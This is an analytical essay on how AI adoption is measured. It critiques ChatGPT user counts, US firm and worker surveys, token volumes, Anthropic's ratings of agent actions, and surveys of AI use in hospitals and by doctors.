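The best-known claim about ChatGPT's growth, that it reached 100 million users in two months, came from analysts at the bank UBS. They used website visit data from the firm Similarweb to estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, according to Inquirer Business' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). About 13 million people visited on an average day. Wodecki's *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (2023) reports that the analysts said TikTok took nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram took two and a half years. Those two figures came from a different firm, Sensor Tower, according to Synthedia's *OpenAI Rides ChatGPT Momentum to 667M Website Visits, 4B Page Views*.

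ChatGPT took about a year to reach 100 million weekly users by OpenAI's own count. The two-month figure is also correct, but it counts people who visited at least once during a month when ChatGPT was being widely discussed.

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor object that two months is too short to change how anyone works. They also think the popular version of the chart makes unfair comparisons. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter were of little use until a person's friends had joined, whereas ChatGPT was useful to its first user. Spotify began by invitation only, and Netflix charged a subscription for a small catalogue. The chart also omits Pokémon Go and Threads, which grew as fast as ChatGPT or faster, and Threads then disappointed. These are good reasons not to treat the chart as evidence that the usual barriers to diffusion have fallen.

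ChatGPT's weekly user count grew sixfold between August 2024 and September 2026, and curiosity can't explain most of that growth. This weakens their remaining objection, that growth slowed sharply once the curious had tried ChatGPT. They based it on an apparent rise from 100 million users to only 200 million a year later. If the 100 million figure is the UBS estimate, they compared monthly visitors with weekly users, which exaggerates the slowdown.

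A newer chart, in The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, shows that Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion. Four years is long enough for habits to form, so this chart is better evidence of lasting popularity than the two-month chart, but it still compares a chatbot with a social network.

### How many users got the "thinking" models

Narayanan and Kapoor write that less than 1% of ChatGPT's users used "thinking" models on a given day, but that figure applied only to free users. It appears to come from a statement by Altman that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog on 10 August 2025. Altman said that the daily share had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

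The correction makes little difference to the total. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT had 35 million individual subscribers in July 2025, about 5% of weekly users. If all of them behaved like Plus users, the overall share would have been at most about 1.3% before the change and about 8% after it.

Altman's figures date from the first days of GPT-5, which chose a model automatically, so some of the increase may have come from curiosity. Even so, tens of millions of people were probably getting answers from a different kind of system within days, and the weekly count would not show that change. Anyone using the count to measure exposure would also need to know which model answered, because a record of few failures by the old model is only indirect evidence about the new one.

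### Reach without stakes or reliance

The weekly count is good evidence of reach. Even if a fifth of the accounts were duplicates, nearly a billion people would be using ChatGPT every week. OpenAI reports that people who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of active users, and Epoch AI says India has more than twice as many users as the United States. Surveys of American firms and workers would therefore miss most of ChatGPT's users. The count also shows how many people a new default, including a harmful one, can reach within days.

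The 1.9% of messages about relationships and personal reflection comes to about 50 million a day at June 2025's volume. This supports the consumer-exposure view, because even a rare kind of private use can involve millions of people. The figure doesn't show how many of those messages were high-stakes, and most were presumably about ordinary worries.

Reliance is even harder to measure from usage records, because it depends on what people do after they close the product. Two people may ask ChatGPT how much of a painkiller they can safely take and get the same answer. If one then reads the packet and the other takes the tablets without checking, OpenAI's records of the two conversations could still be identical.

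## What surveys of firms and workers record

OpenAI can see what people send to ChatGPT, but not whether an employer relies on the answers. Economists and statisticians survey firms and workers to try to find out. Their estimates for the United States at the end of 2025 ranged from 18% to 78%.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve Board, compares three surveys. The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to firms every two weeks. Economists run the Real-Time Population Survey, which reaches 5,000 to 6,000 individuals each quarter. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, 1,032 executives answered questions about AI in November 2025.

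| Survey | Who answers | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Someone at the firm | Did the business use AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks? | 18% of firms |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Do you use generative AI for your job? | 41% of workers |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Which of seven kinds of AI technology does the firm use? | 78% of workers are at firms that use AI, 54% at firms that use large language models |

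### Why the three figures differ

The Census Bureau's 18% is the share of firms that use AI, while the Atlanta Fed's 78% is weighted by employment, so it is the share of workers whose firms use AI. The two measures can differ widely because about 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but firms with 250 or more provide 56% of the jobs. Suppose nine firms have ten workers each and a tenth has 910. If only the largest uses AI, 10% of firms use it, but 91% of workers are at a firm that does. That 91% includes any workers at the largest firm who have never used AI themselves.

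Allen thinks the results diverge mainly because of differences in samples and in the unit of analysis. Those differences explain less of the gap between the two surveys of firms than they seem to. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that weighting the Census answers by employment raises the figure from 18% to only 32%, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap. The Atlanta Fed's figure is still 69% without weights. Large firms are far more common in its sample than in the economy, but that can't fully explain the gap either, because only 37% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI in the Census survey in the spring of 2026.

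The wording probably explains some of the remaining difference between the surveys. The Atlanta Fed's list of technologies includes robotics, autonomous vehicles and "data processing using machine learning", so an executive may tick something she wouldn't have thought of as AI. The Census Bureau's written definition is just as broad, covering predictive analytics, text analytics and image processing, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*. But the Bureau asks a single yes-or-no question with a few examples, which is easier to answer "no" without much thought.

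Allen also suggests that firms in the Census survey may have learned from an older, narrower question to report only substantial use. That was plausible in 2025 but is a poor explanation now, because the Bureau draws a new sample every year and leaves firms out for at least a year after they have been in one. The last sample to have received the older question finished in late July 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*. If habit had been lowering the reported rate of use, the rate should have jumped when new firms came in, but it rose only from 21.5% to 21.8%.

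The surveys also differ in who answers them. Executives may know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census form, and around one in ten Census respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI. But executives may also feel pressure to say yes, since investors and boards now expect AI projects. Only about 10% of the firms the Census Bureau contacted for its detailed AI questions responded. If firms that use AI were more or less willing to respond than others, the result would be biased, and nobody could tell in which direction from the answers alone. The Census figure is still the best available estimate of AI adoption among firms, but neither 32% nor 78% is a settled estimate of the share of workers at firms that use AI.

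Survey results also depend on the period a question covers. The main question in the Real-Time Population Survey doesn't specify one. Of the workers surveyed in a single month, 41% said they used generative AI for their job, 35% had used it in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily that week.

### The Census question that changed

Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". A law firm that had used a chatbot only to write a job advertisement could truthfully answer no. The Bureau says it had meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. From 17 November, it asked whether a business had used AI "in any of its business functions".

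Allen's growth figures imply that just under 10% of firms were answering yes in September 2025. The first reading under the new wording, for 3 to 16 November, was 17.3%, according to Kent Applied. The share had risen by only 3.9 percentage points over the previous year, so two months of growth at that pace would account for less than one point of the nearly eight-point jump. There are no readings in between to check this, because a government shutdown stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November.

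The jump varied by industry in a way that fits a change in the question's wording. In manufacturing the share more than doubled, from about 5% to 12%, while in professional services it rose from about 23% to 33%. Many manufacturers were probably already using AI for office work, which the old question didn't cover, rather than suddenly adding it to their production lines that autumn.

Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, plotted the two series separately because a chart that joined them would appear to show a boom. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% answered yes in September 2025 and about 30% in February 2026.

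The growth since then is much better evidence, because the question stayed the same for almost a year. The share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% by 4 October 2026, an increase of about two fifths. The number of weekly ChatGPT users that OpenAI announced rose by about half over roughly the same period, so adoption by firms started low but did not grow much more slowly than ChatGPT's user base. Firms also predicted their adoption well. In the winter of 2025–26 they expected 22% to be using AI within six months, and 21.8% were using it in late July.

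The Census Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 had told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The survey now asks whether firms use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the technology was formerly called AI. The bureau also changed the examples, which now include forecasting, pricing and quality control. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first round with the new wording, and that nobody has established the cause. The share answering yes slipped from 24.6% to 24.2%, but among firms that answered yes or no it rose slightly, from 27% to 28%, so the drop is not a sign that firms were giving up AI.

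The latest reading, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, is 25.0%.

### What firms do with it

The Census Bureau added a longer set of questions to the survey from November 2025 to February 2026, and about 117,000 businesses responded. Using these responses, Kathryn Bonney and five co-authors report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions on the form. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52% of these firms, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and information technology at 41%. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common.

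Use was much higher in some sectors. In information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% of very large firms used AI. For firms of all sizes, the U.S. Census Bureau put the share at 39.7% in information and 33.9% in finance and insurance in early May 2026, compared with around 14% in retail. The shares in the two leading sectors had not changed significantly since December.

Bonney and her co-authors also looked at workers' use of AI. Workers used AI in their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms reported using AI in a business function. So in at least 5% of firms, workers were using AI but the firm did not report using it in any function. The question about workers referred to "any work-related tasks that support business functions", as quoted in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. It is hard to see how AI could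 help with such a task without being used in a business function. Presumably some respondents took the question about functions to mean tools the firm had officially adopted, as a manager at the nurse's hospital might.

Weighted by employment, the 23% becomes 41%, meaning that 41% of workers are at firms where at least some people use AI for their tasks. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% is the share of workers who use generative AI for their own jobs. The two figures don't confirm each other, because for 41% of all workers to be users, everyone at the firms in the Census figure would have to be one. Even the 35% of workers who had used generative AI in the past week would make up about 85% of the staff at those firms if they all worked there. Some of the mismatch may come from people who work for the government or for themselves, whom a household survey can reach and the Census survey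 of employers leaves out. But many respondents to the Census survey probably don't know what their colleagues are doing.

Allen doubts that hidden use is still a major reason for the differences between surveys, because executives already report such high rates. But their figures don't rule it out. If 54% of workers are at firms that use language models, about three in four people at those firms would have to use generative AI to produce the 41%. That share may be right for some offices, but it seems high for firms that also employ drivers, cleaners and warehouse staff.

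The tasks were mostly clerical. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% said they used it for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. Two thirds of the firms using AI said it only helped people with their tasks, without replacing any or creating new ones. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. 2% of firms reported a fall in employment because of AI.

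One result in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* supports the distinction that Narayanan and Kapoor draw between adoption and diffusion. Firms that used AI in more functions, or had invested more in changing their operations around it, were more likely to report falls in employment. Once the researchers accounted for both factors, workers' own use of AI for tasks had no significant link to those falls. This is only a correlation, and few firms reported any falls, but it is what one would expect if a firm has to reorganise before AI changes much about how it runs.

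### Hours and pay

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who built the generative AI questions in the Real-Time Population Survey, estimated that generative AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of US work hours in August 2024. The range is wide because workers give only rough answers about how long they use a tool.

Between November 2024 and November 2025, the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 31% to 41%, and the share using it daily rose from about 9% to 12%. This could still amount to a small share of work hours. If daily users spent a quarter of their working time with it, and everyone else who had used it that week spent one hour out of forty, generative AI would be involved in roughly 3% to 4% of work hours. These assumptions are invented, and heavier use by the daily group would raise the total quickly.

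The most careful study of how such use affects jobs is Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), which surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. It covered 11 occupations in which chatbots were expected to help most, including accountants, financial advisers, legal professionals, software developers and teachers. Statistics Denmark could link each answer to official records, so the study didn't have to rely on workers' own reports of their pay and hours.

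The surveys found substantial chatbot use even at workplaces that neither encouraged it nor provided tools or training. About 40% of workers there had used a chatbot for work, and about 7% did so daily. Where employers encouraged use and provided both tools and training, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily. These figures partly support both sides of the argument about diffusion. As Scott Alexander argued, people in professional jobs do take up chatbots without waiting for an institution, but daily use was four times as common where the institution had acted. Some of that difference may be because employers invested where staff were already keen.

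Humlum and Vestergaard then compared how earnings and hours changed after ChatGPT's release for workers who adopted chatbots and for similar workers who did not. Up to December 2024, the average difference was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day or reported large productivity gains. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't hire or dismiss staff differently from others.

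Chatbots had nonetheless changed some users' work. About 17% of users at workplaces with some employer initiative had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, such as checking the quality of output and writing rules for chatbot use, compared with 8% elsewhere. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks, which may explain why their hours and pay did not change. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives at firms in four countries, and nine in ten also reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over three years.

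These results are strong evidence against large early effects on pay and hours, at least for the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. They are not evidence about safety. If a lawyer files a brief that cites an invented precedent, her client may lose the case, but her recorded hours and salary that month stay the same.

### No survey asks about the stakes

None of these surveys records whether a use is high-stakes. The Census Bureau's list of functions gives the best indication of where in a firm a mistake would have its effect, but it is a poor guide to how serious the mistake would be. Customer service at an insurer, for example, includes both giving out the opening hours and telling people whether their operation is covered.

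The Census questions about tasks help show whether AI advises or acts, since a firm that says AI only helps its staff is probably describing advisory use. But the answers don't show whether anyone checks the advice, or which tasks other firms have handed over to AI. Sorting incoming post and refusing loan applications would both count as replacing a task.

AI use may be moving towards decisions with more at stake. In the Goldman Sachs survey of its training programme's alumni, the share of AI-using owners who applied AI to financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, according to The Tribune. A bad forecast could bankrupt a small company, or the owner could look at it alongside several others and then do what she had already planned. The survey doesn't distinguish between these cases.

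A more useful survey would ask whether an AI output had influenced a decision about anyone's treatment, money, liberty or physical safety in the past two weeks. It would also ask how many such decisions there were and whether a competent person reviewed them first. Some firms would be unable to answer, which would also be worth knowing. Banks' own lists of their AI systems already contain part of this information.

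Without such questions, low adoption among firms is weak evidence that high-stakes use is rare, because high-stakes decisions are spread unevenly across firms. A few large lenders or insurers could make many of them, even though most firms that report using AI are probably doing nothing dangerous with it. The uses they report are mostly marketing and writing.

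## What token volumes and records of agents' actions show

Token totals include automated work that counts of chatbot users miss. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, roughly a word fragment. When a lender's software sends loan applications to a language model, the model's owner processes more tokens, but the count of chatbot users stays the same. Token totals also rise when people use AI more heavily, though they rise for many other reasons unrelated to how many decisions depend on AI.

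### What goes into a token total

A token total usually includes both the text that goes into a model and the text that comes out. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to more than 300 models. By late 2025 the average request had over 6,000 tokens of input and about 400 of output, so input made up more than nine tenths of the total. The average input had been about 1,500 tokens in early 2024.

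Much of this input is repeated text. Each time someone sends a message, a chatbot's software typically resends the earlier conversation to the model. An agent working on a long file may resend the whole file at every step.

Output tokens include the hidden reasoning of "thinking" models, which users may never see and which can greatly increase the count. According to The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May's total*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 used about 17 times as many tokens as the previous version.

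Models also process tokens while nobody is watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it stopped. The median stretch was about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes. Other software calls a model on a schedule and has no user.

### A chest-pain question and a misaligned button

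Suppose a woman uses a chatbot's answers about chest pain to decide whether to call an ambulance. Her first question is 100 tokens long and the answer is 400. She then asks a follow-up question of 100 tokens. The software sends the model the whole conversation, now 600 tokens, and the model writes another 400. The two exchanges total 1,500 tokens.

A programmer asks a coding agent to fix a misaligned button on a shop's website. The code is in a 20,000-token file, a realistic length because Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens. If the agent takes 50 steps, rereading the file and writing 400 tokens at each one, it processes 1.02 million tokens. That is 680 times as many as in the chest-pain conversation, for one user and a decision that hardly matters.

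Token use can also grow without any change in what people ask. The woman's first question and answer took 500 tokens. Suppose the company moves her to a "thinking" model that writes 17 times as much, or 6,800 tokens, and the chatbot reads ten web pages of 4,300 tokens each before answering. The same question now takes 49,900 tokens, about a hundred times as many, but she is still one user making one decision. Her risk may have changed, because the new answer could be better or worse, but we can't tell which from the token total.

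The opposite can happen too. A model that refuses a loan may need to write only one word.

OpenAI's growth shows how hard these totals are to interpret. Altman said in October 2024 that the company's token volume had risen 50-fold since November 2023, while the number of ChatGPT users had grown about 2.5 to 3 times. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that tokens per user may have risen by up to 20 times. But Altman's figure covered all of OpenAI's systems, including those that other companies' software uses, and a few large business customers could have produced much of the increase. He also didn't say whether he was counting input tokens, output tokens or both.

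### Google's quadrillions

Google publishes two kinds of token totals. One covers its AI products for consumers and developers together, and reached over 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) tokens a month in May 2026, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. The other covers only its application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other organisations' software sends requests to Google's models. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put this total at 32 billion tokens a minute on an earnings call in October 2026, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*.

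The table converts the API figures to 30-day months. The earlier figures come from Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) and Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*.

| Date | What the total covers | Tokens per month |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | All AI products | 0.98 quadrillion |
| Autumn 2025 | All AI products | 1.3 quadrillion |
| Autumn 2025 | APIs only | 0.3 quadrillion |
| Spring 2026 | APIs only | 0.7 quadrillion |
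| May 2026 | All AI products | 3.2 quadrillion |
| July 2026 | APIs only | 0.95 quadrillion |
| October 2026 | APIs only | 1.4 quadrillion |

In spring 2026, the APIs accounted for roughly a quarter of Google's tokens. Most of the rest presumably came from Google's own products. These include AI Overviews, the written answers at the top of ordinary search results, which people can receive without meaning to use AI.

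*Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, in The Decoder, argues that such totals mostly reflect computing effort, not real use. That is a good reason to distrust the larger total, but it is less convincing for the APIs, because businesses generally pay for the tokens they use there and have little reason to buy tokens they don't need. API traffic grew more than fourfold in a year, so other organisations are probably running a lot more work through Google's models. Over roughly the same period, the Gemini app's monthly users grew by only about half, from about 650 million to a billion, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

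Token totals don't show what kind of work the AI is doing. Pichai said in July that nearly 500 cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past year. He also named the bank HSBC, which uses Google's business AI platform for wealth management, and the department store Macy's, which uses it for shopping. Bad investment advice and a bad shoe recommendation would be counted the same way in a token total. Pichai also said Google couldn't meet all the demand, so the total depends partly on how many chips the company has.

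### What OpenRouter's traffic was for

Aubakirova and colleagues, some at OpenRouter and others at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), studied what tokens were used for. They had records of billions of requests, covering over 100 trillion tokens, but not the text itself. OpenRouter ran about 0.25% of prompts and responses through a Google classifier that sorted them by subject.

Programming rose from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to over 50% late in the year, though the starting figure is uncertain because consistent labels only became available in May. Programming's share of tokens is also higher than its share of requests, because programming prompts are three to four times as long as general ones, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. At that length, half the tokens would come from only about a fifth to a quarter of requests.

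Roleplay, such as interactive stories and games, was the other very large category. Health, law and finance were among the twelve most common categories but were much smaller. Health requests covered medical research, counselling, treatment and diagnosis, and no single topic made up more than a quarter of them. Finance requests were similarly spread across topics such as foreign exchange and accounting. So people did send requests about high-stakes subjects through OpenRouter, but a label such as "treatment" doesn't distinguish a doctor checking a dose from a student writing an essay.

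The sample probably understates high-stakes use. OpenRouter classified prompts only from users who had agreed to it in return for a discount, and a hospital or law firm with confidential files has good reason to refuse. The classifier also read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. If a prompt began with general instructions to the software and a patient's history came after that limit, the classifier could easily miss that the prompt was medical.

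OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Many are developers who want to switch between models, and over 80% of the tokens were in English. Programming made up over half of OpenRouter's tokens, but only 4.2% of the ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues studied. These results are compatible because the users and the units (tokens and messages) are so different, but neither describes AI use in general. OpenRouter is also small. According to a16z's *The State of AI*, it had grown from roughly 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion a year, about what Google processed in one day in May 2026.

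Aubakirova and colleagues also claim that the median request is now part of an agent's work and no longer a simple question. Their figures on request length are averages, so they don't establish this. A minority of very long programming requests could raise the average while the typical request stayed short.

### How Anthropic rated a million actions

Anthropic's study of agents is the closest anyone has come to measuring stakes directly in a large sample of traffic. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 "tool calls" made through the company's public API in late 2025 and early 2026. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running code or sending a message. Anthropic's own model, Claude, rated the risk of each call from 1 (an error would have no consequences) to 10 (an error could cause substantial harm), and also rated how independently the agent seemed to be acting. The researchers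 then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

Most actions were low-risk. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all actions, and no other field made up more than a few percent. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73%, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

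These results fit the slow-diffusion view fairly well, at least for agents. Anthropic suggests, in line with Narayanan and Kapoor's thinking, that trust could develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance than in programming. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but checking an agent's output in the other fields may take much more effort. Still, a field's share can stay small while its use grows quickly. If finance stayed at 3% of a company's traffic while the total grew fourfold, agents would be taking four times as many financial actions.

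The researchers treat the 73% as an upper bound because, when they checked Claude's labels, it had sometimes labelled actions as having human involvement when they had none. It was nearly always right when it labelled an action as having no human involved. Involvement also fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. A human who is involved may also not be competent to check the action, or may not be looking at it.

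As Claude Code's users gained experience, they became less likely to approve each step. New users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets these interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That may be right, but its researchers acknowledge that experienced users may have been doing harder tasks that needed more correction.

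Whether an action can be reversed is a poor measure of how severe its consequences could be. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is usually harmless. A lender can reverse a loan refusal in its database, but by then the applicant may have lost the house. If an agent shows a doctor the wrong patient's record, there may be nothing to reverse, but the doctor could still prescribe based on that record.

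Average risk scores can also hide high-stakes cases. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4, and moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 4.8. Trading cryptocurrency autonomously for profit scored only 2.2, less than the 3.6 for installing bug fixes on live web applications, although a trading agent could lose someone's savings. If nine trades score 1 and the tenth scores 10, the average is 1.9.

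### A developer rating its own traffic

Anthropic can see agents' actions that outsiders can't, and its study shows that agents are at least attempting some high-stakes tasks. Repeating the study in the same way could also show whether riskier uses are growing. The researchers say the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging how risky any one action is.

The study can't establish how often agents cause harm, because the researchers didn't follow what happened after each action. They don't know whether the trades went through, for example, and a customer's staff may review an action after it leaves Anthropic's systems. The researchers also couldn't tell whether many of the actions were real, and they think many of the riskiest ones were security tests.

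The researchers left out groups of actions that came from too few customers, which is a bigger problem for measuring high-stakes use. This protects privacy, but if only two hospitals were using agents to adjust drug doses, their use would not appear among the published groups. Each step is also counted separately in the sample, so a coding agent that edits a file fifty times counts fifty times, while an agent that makes one decision about a patient may count once.

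Claude also rated its own actions. If it took a dangerous action because it failed to detect the danger, it might well miss the danger again when rating the action. Anthropic validated the ratings against internal data where it could, but privacy limits prevented its researchers from reading customers' data. The company also has a commercial interest in its agents looking safe. These problems don't mean that the ratings are wrong, and Anthropic published many of the weaknesses itself. An independent auditor could check the ratings by having a different company's model rate the same actions and by asking a sample of customers which actions had affected a real patient, account or machine.

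## Hospitals and clinics

Two American surveys break down AI use in medicine by task, which user counts and token totals can't do. The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals about their information technology every year, with funding from the US government's health IT office. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found from the 2025 answers that 81% of hospitals used AI of some kind. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveys individual doctors, and published its latest results in *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026).

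The table lists the main uses, roughly from least to most consequential.

| Use | Hospitals, 2025 | Doctors, early 2026 | Who has to approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from recorded visits | 73% | 28%, including charts and billing codes | The hospital or practice |
| Suggested billing codes | 45% | Included above | The hospital or practice |
| Draft replies to patients | 42% | 19% | The hospital, then whoever sends the reply |
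| Reading medical images | 55% | Not reported | Usually a regulator, then the hospital |
| Predicting risks for inpatients | 70% | Not reported | Usually the hospital |
| Recommending treatments | 41% | Not reported | Usually the hospital |
| Decision support or help with diagnosis | 54% | 17% | The hospital for its own tools, nobody for a chatbot on a doctor's phone |

A hospital counts in the first column even if only one department uses the tool, which helps explain why most of the doctors' figures are so much lower. Many of the doctors work in group or solo practices, not hospitals.

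### How 38% became 81%

The AMA announced in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) that over 80% of physicians now use AI professionally, double the share in 2023. That total combines the 72% of doctors in its 2026 survey who had brought at least one of 17 listed uses into their practice with another 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered. The AMA called the total "awareness or use". The 2023 figure of 38% included only doctors who used AI, because that year's questionnaire had no option for being unsure.

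The 2024 headline had the same problem. *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI* (Henry, 2025) reported for the AMA that 66% of doctors used AI, but that figure included the 18% in the unsure group, and only 48% reported a use.

Excluding doctors who were unsure, the AMA's figures for AI use are 38%, 48% and 72%. The headline figures of 38%, 66% and 81% make adoption appear to be slowing, when actual use was growing faster. The AMA expanded its list of uses from 15 to 17 in 2026, which may have raised the latest figure a little but is unlikely to account for a rise of 24 points.

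### Notes from recorded visits

The most common use of AI in hospitals is ambient documentation, in which software records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a structured note. Because of this use, hospitals have adopted generative AI very quickly. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI in 2024. A year later the figure was 77%.

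Those two numbers aren't quite comparable. The 2024 figure covers only tools built into the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' files, while the 77% also includes separate tools. The 2025 figure for built-in tools alone was 61%, still nearly double the 2024 figure. Richwine and colleagues point out that this growth outpaced hospitals' adoption of EHRs themselves, which the federal government had paid heavily to encourage. In 2024, 56% of hospitals either used built-in generative AI or planned to within a year, so the 61% only slightly exceeded what hospitals had projected, although Richwine and colleagues say that adoption far exceeded it.

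Hospitals took up AI transcription within about three years of ChatGPT's release, which is some evidence against the view that institutions take decades to adopt AI for anything consequential. Narayanan and Kapoor call transcription mundane, but it is high-stakes by the definition used here. Hospitals could adopt it quickly partly because a clinician is supposed to check every note, and partly because few outsiders had to approve it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates only a subset of AI in health care as medical devices. Note-taking software is generally not in that subset.

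So the testing is left to each hospital, and some do it well. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* describes a non-university health system that could find no systematic method for choosing a product. Its staff tested competing products side by side against criteria they had set in advance. They had expected a well-established company to suit them best, but a lesser-known company's product did better with real patients.

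Everson and colleagues compared hospitals' use of generative AI with how thoroughly they had evaluated their older predictive tools. Of the hospitals that had checked most of those tools for accuracy and for bias, and monitored them after installation, 40% already used generative AI in 2024 and another 40% planned to within a year. Of those that had done only one of the three, 61% already used it. The most thorough hospitals held back, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but many less thorough ones went ahead. Hospitals that had done none of the three were the least likely to use it, at 28%, perhaps because many of them had little technology of any kind.

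It is also hard to tell how many visits the software records. The trade site HIT Consultant (2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which about 30% of health systems ran generative AI at scale in some areas and 2% ran it across the whole organisation. Deloitte's sample may differ from the hospital association's, but a hospital that reports using ambient documentation could be using it in only two clinics.

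Trials of these products mostly measure what they do for clinicians. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review article, summarises a randomised trial of DAX and Nabla. Both improved clinicians' scores on a well-being questionnaire, by 2.8 and 2.7 points. DAX also made the work feel less demanding, although the plausible range for that effect is wide, from a small reduction to one about nine times as large. A separate multi-site study found that clinicians spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the EHR for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, and fitted in about one extra visit every two weeks.

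Those benefits are modest and believable, and none of them concerns patients' safety. The same review cites studies that found invented and omitted content in AI-written notes, and it recommends more research on patient outcomes. It also cites a rollout with more than 2.5 million uses as evidence of clinicians' satisfaction and efficiency. If researchers had followed up every use and found no serious injury, they could have put the rate of serious injury below about 1.2 in a million. Without any follow-up, the 2.5 million uses are good evidence that clinicians like the product but very little evidence of how often it hurts anyone.

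### Billing, messages and handovers

Administrative uses have grown fast too. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports on hospitals that used predictive AI, meaning models that classify people or score their risks. The share of these hospitals using it to simplify billing rose from 36% to 61% in one year, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. A wrong prediction about who will miss an appointment rarely injures anyone. Billing errors can be expensive for patients, but they usually have time to dispute them.

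Messages to patients are harder to classify as high-stakes or low-stakes. In the AMA's survey, 19% of doctors used AI to draft replies to patients, up from 9% in 2024. A reply might confirm an appointment or tell a patient whether to worry about a new pain. Clinicians protect patients by reading the drafts before sending them, but neither survey measured how carefully they read.

Other uses have less of that protection. About a third of hospitals use AI to summarise a patient's chart when one nurse hands over to the next. The incoming nurse wasn't there for the previous shift, so she would find it hard to notice an omission. About a third of hospitals (32%) have a chatbot that deals with patients directly. Richwine and colleagues don't report whether those chatbots give directions to the car park or advice about symptoms. Advice about symptoms would be among the most consequential uses in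 the survey.

### Image reading and the FDA's list

The FDA regulates software that reads scans, and it keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices that companies may legally sell in the United States. The list had over 1,600 entries by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026).

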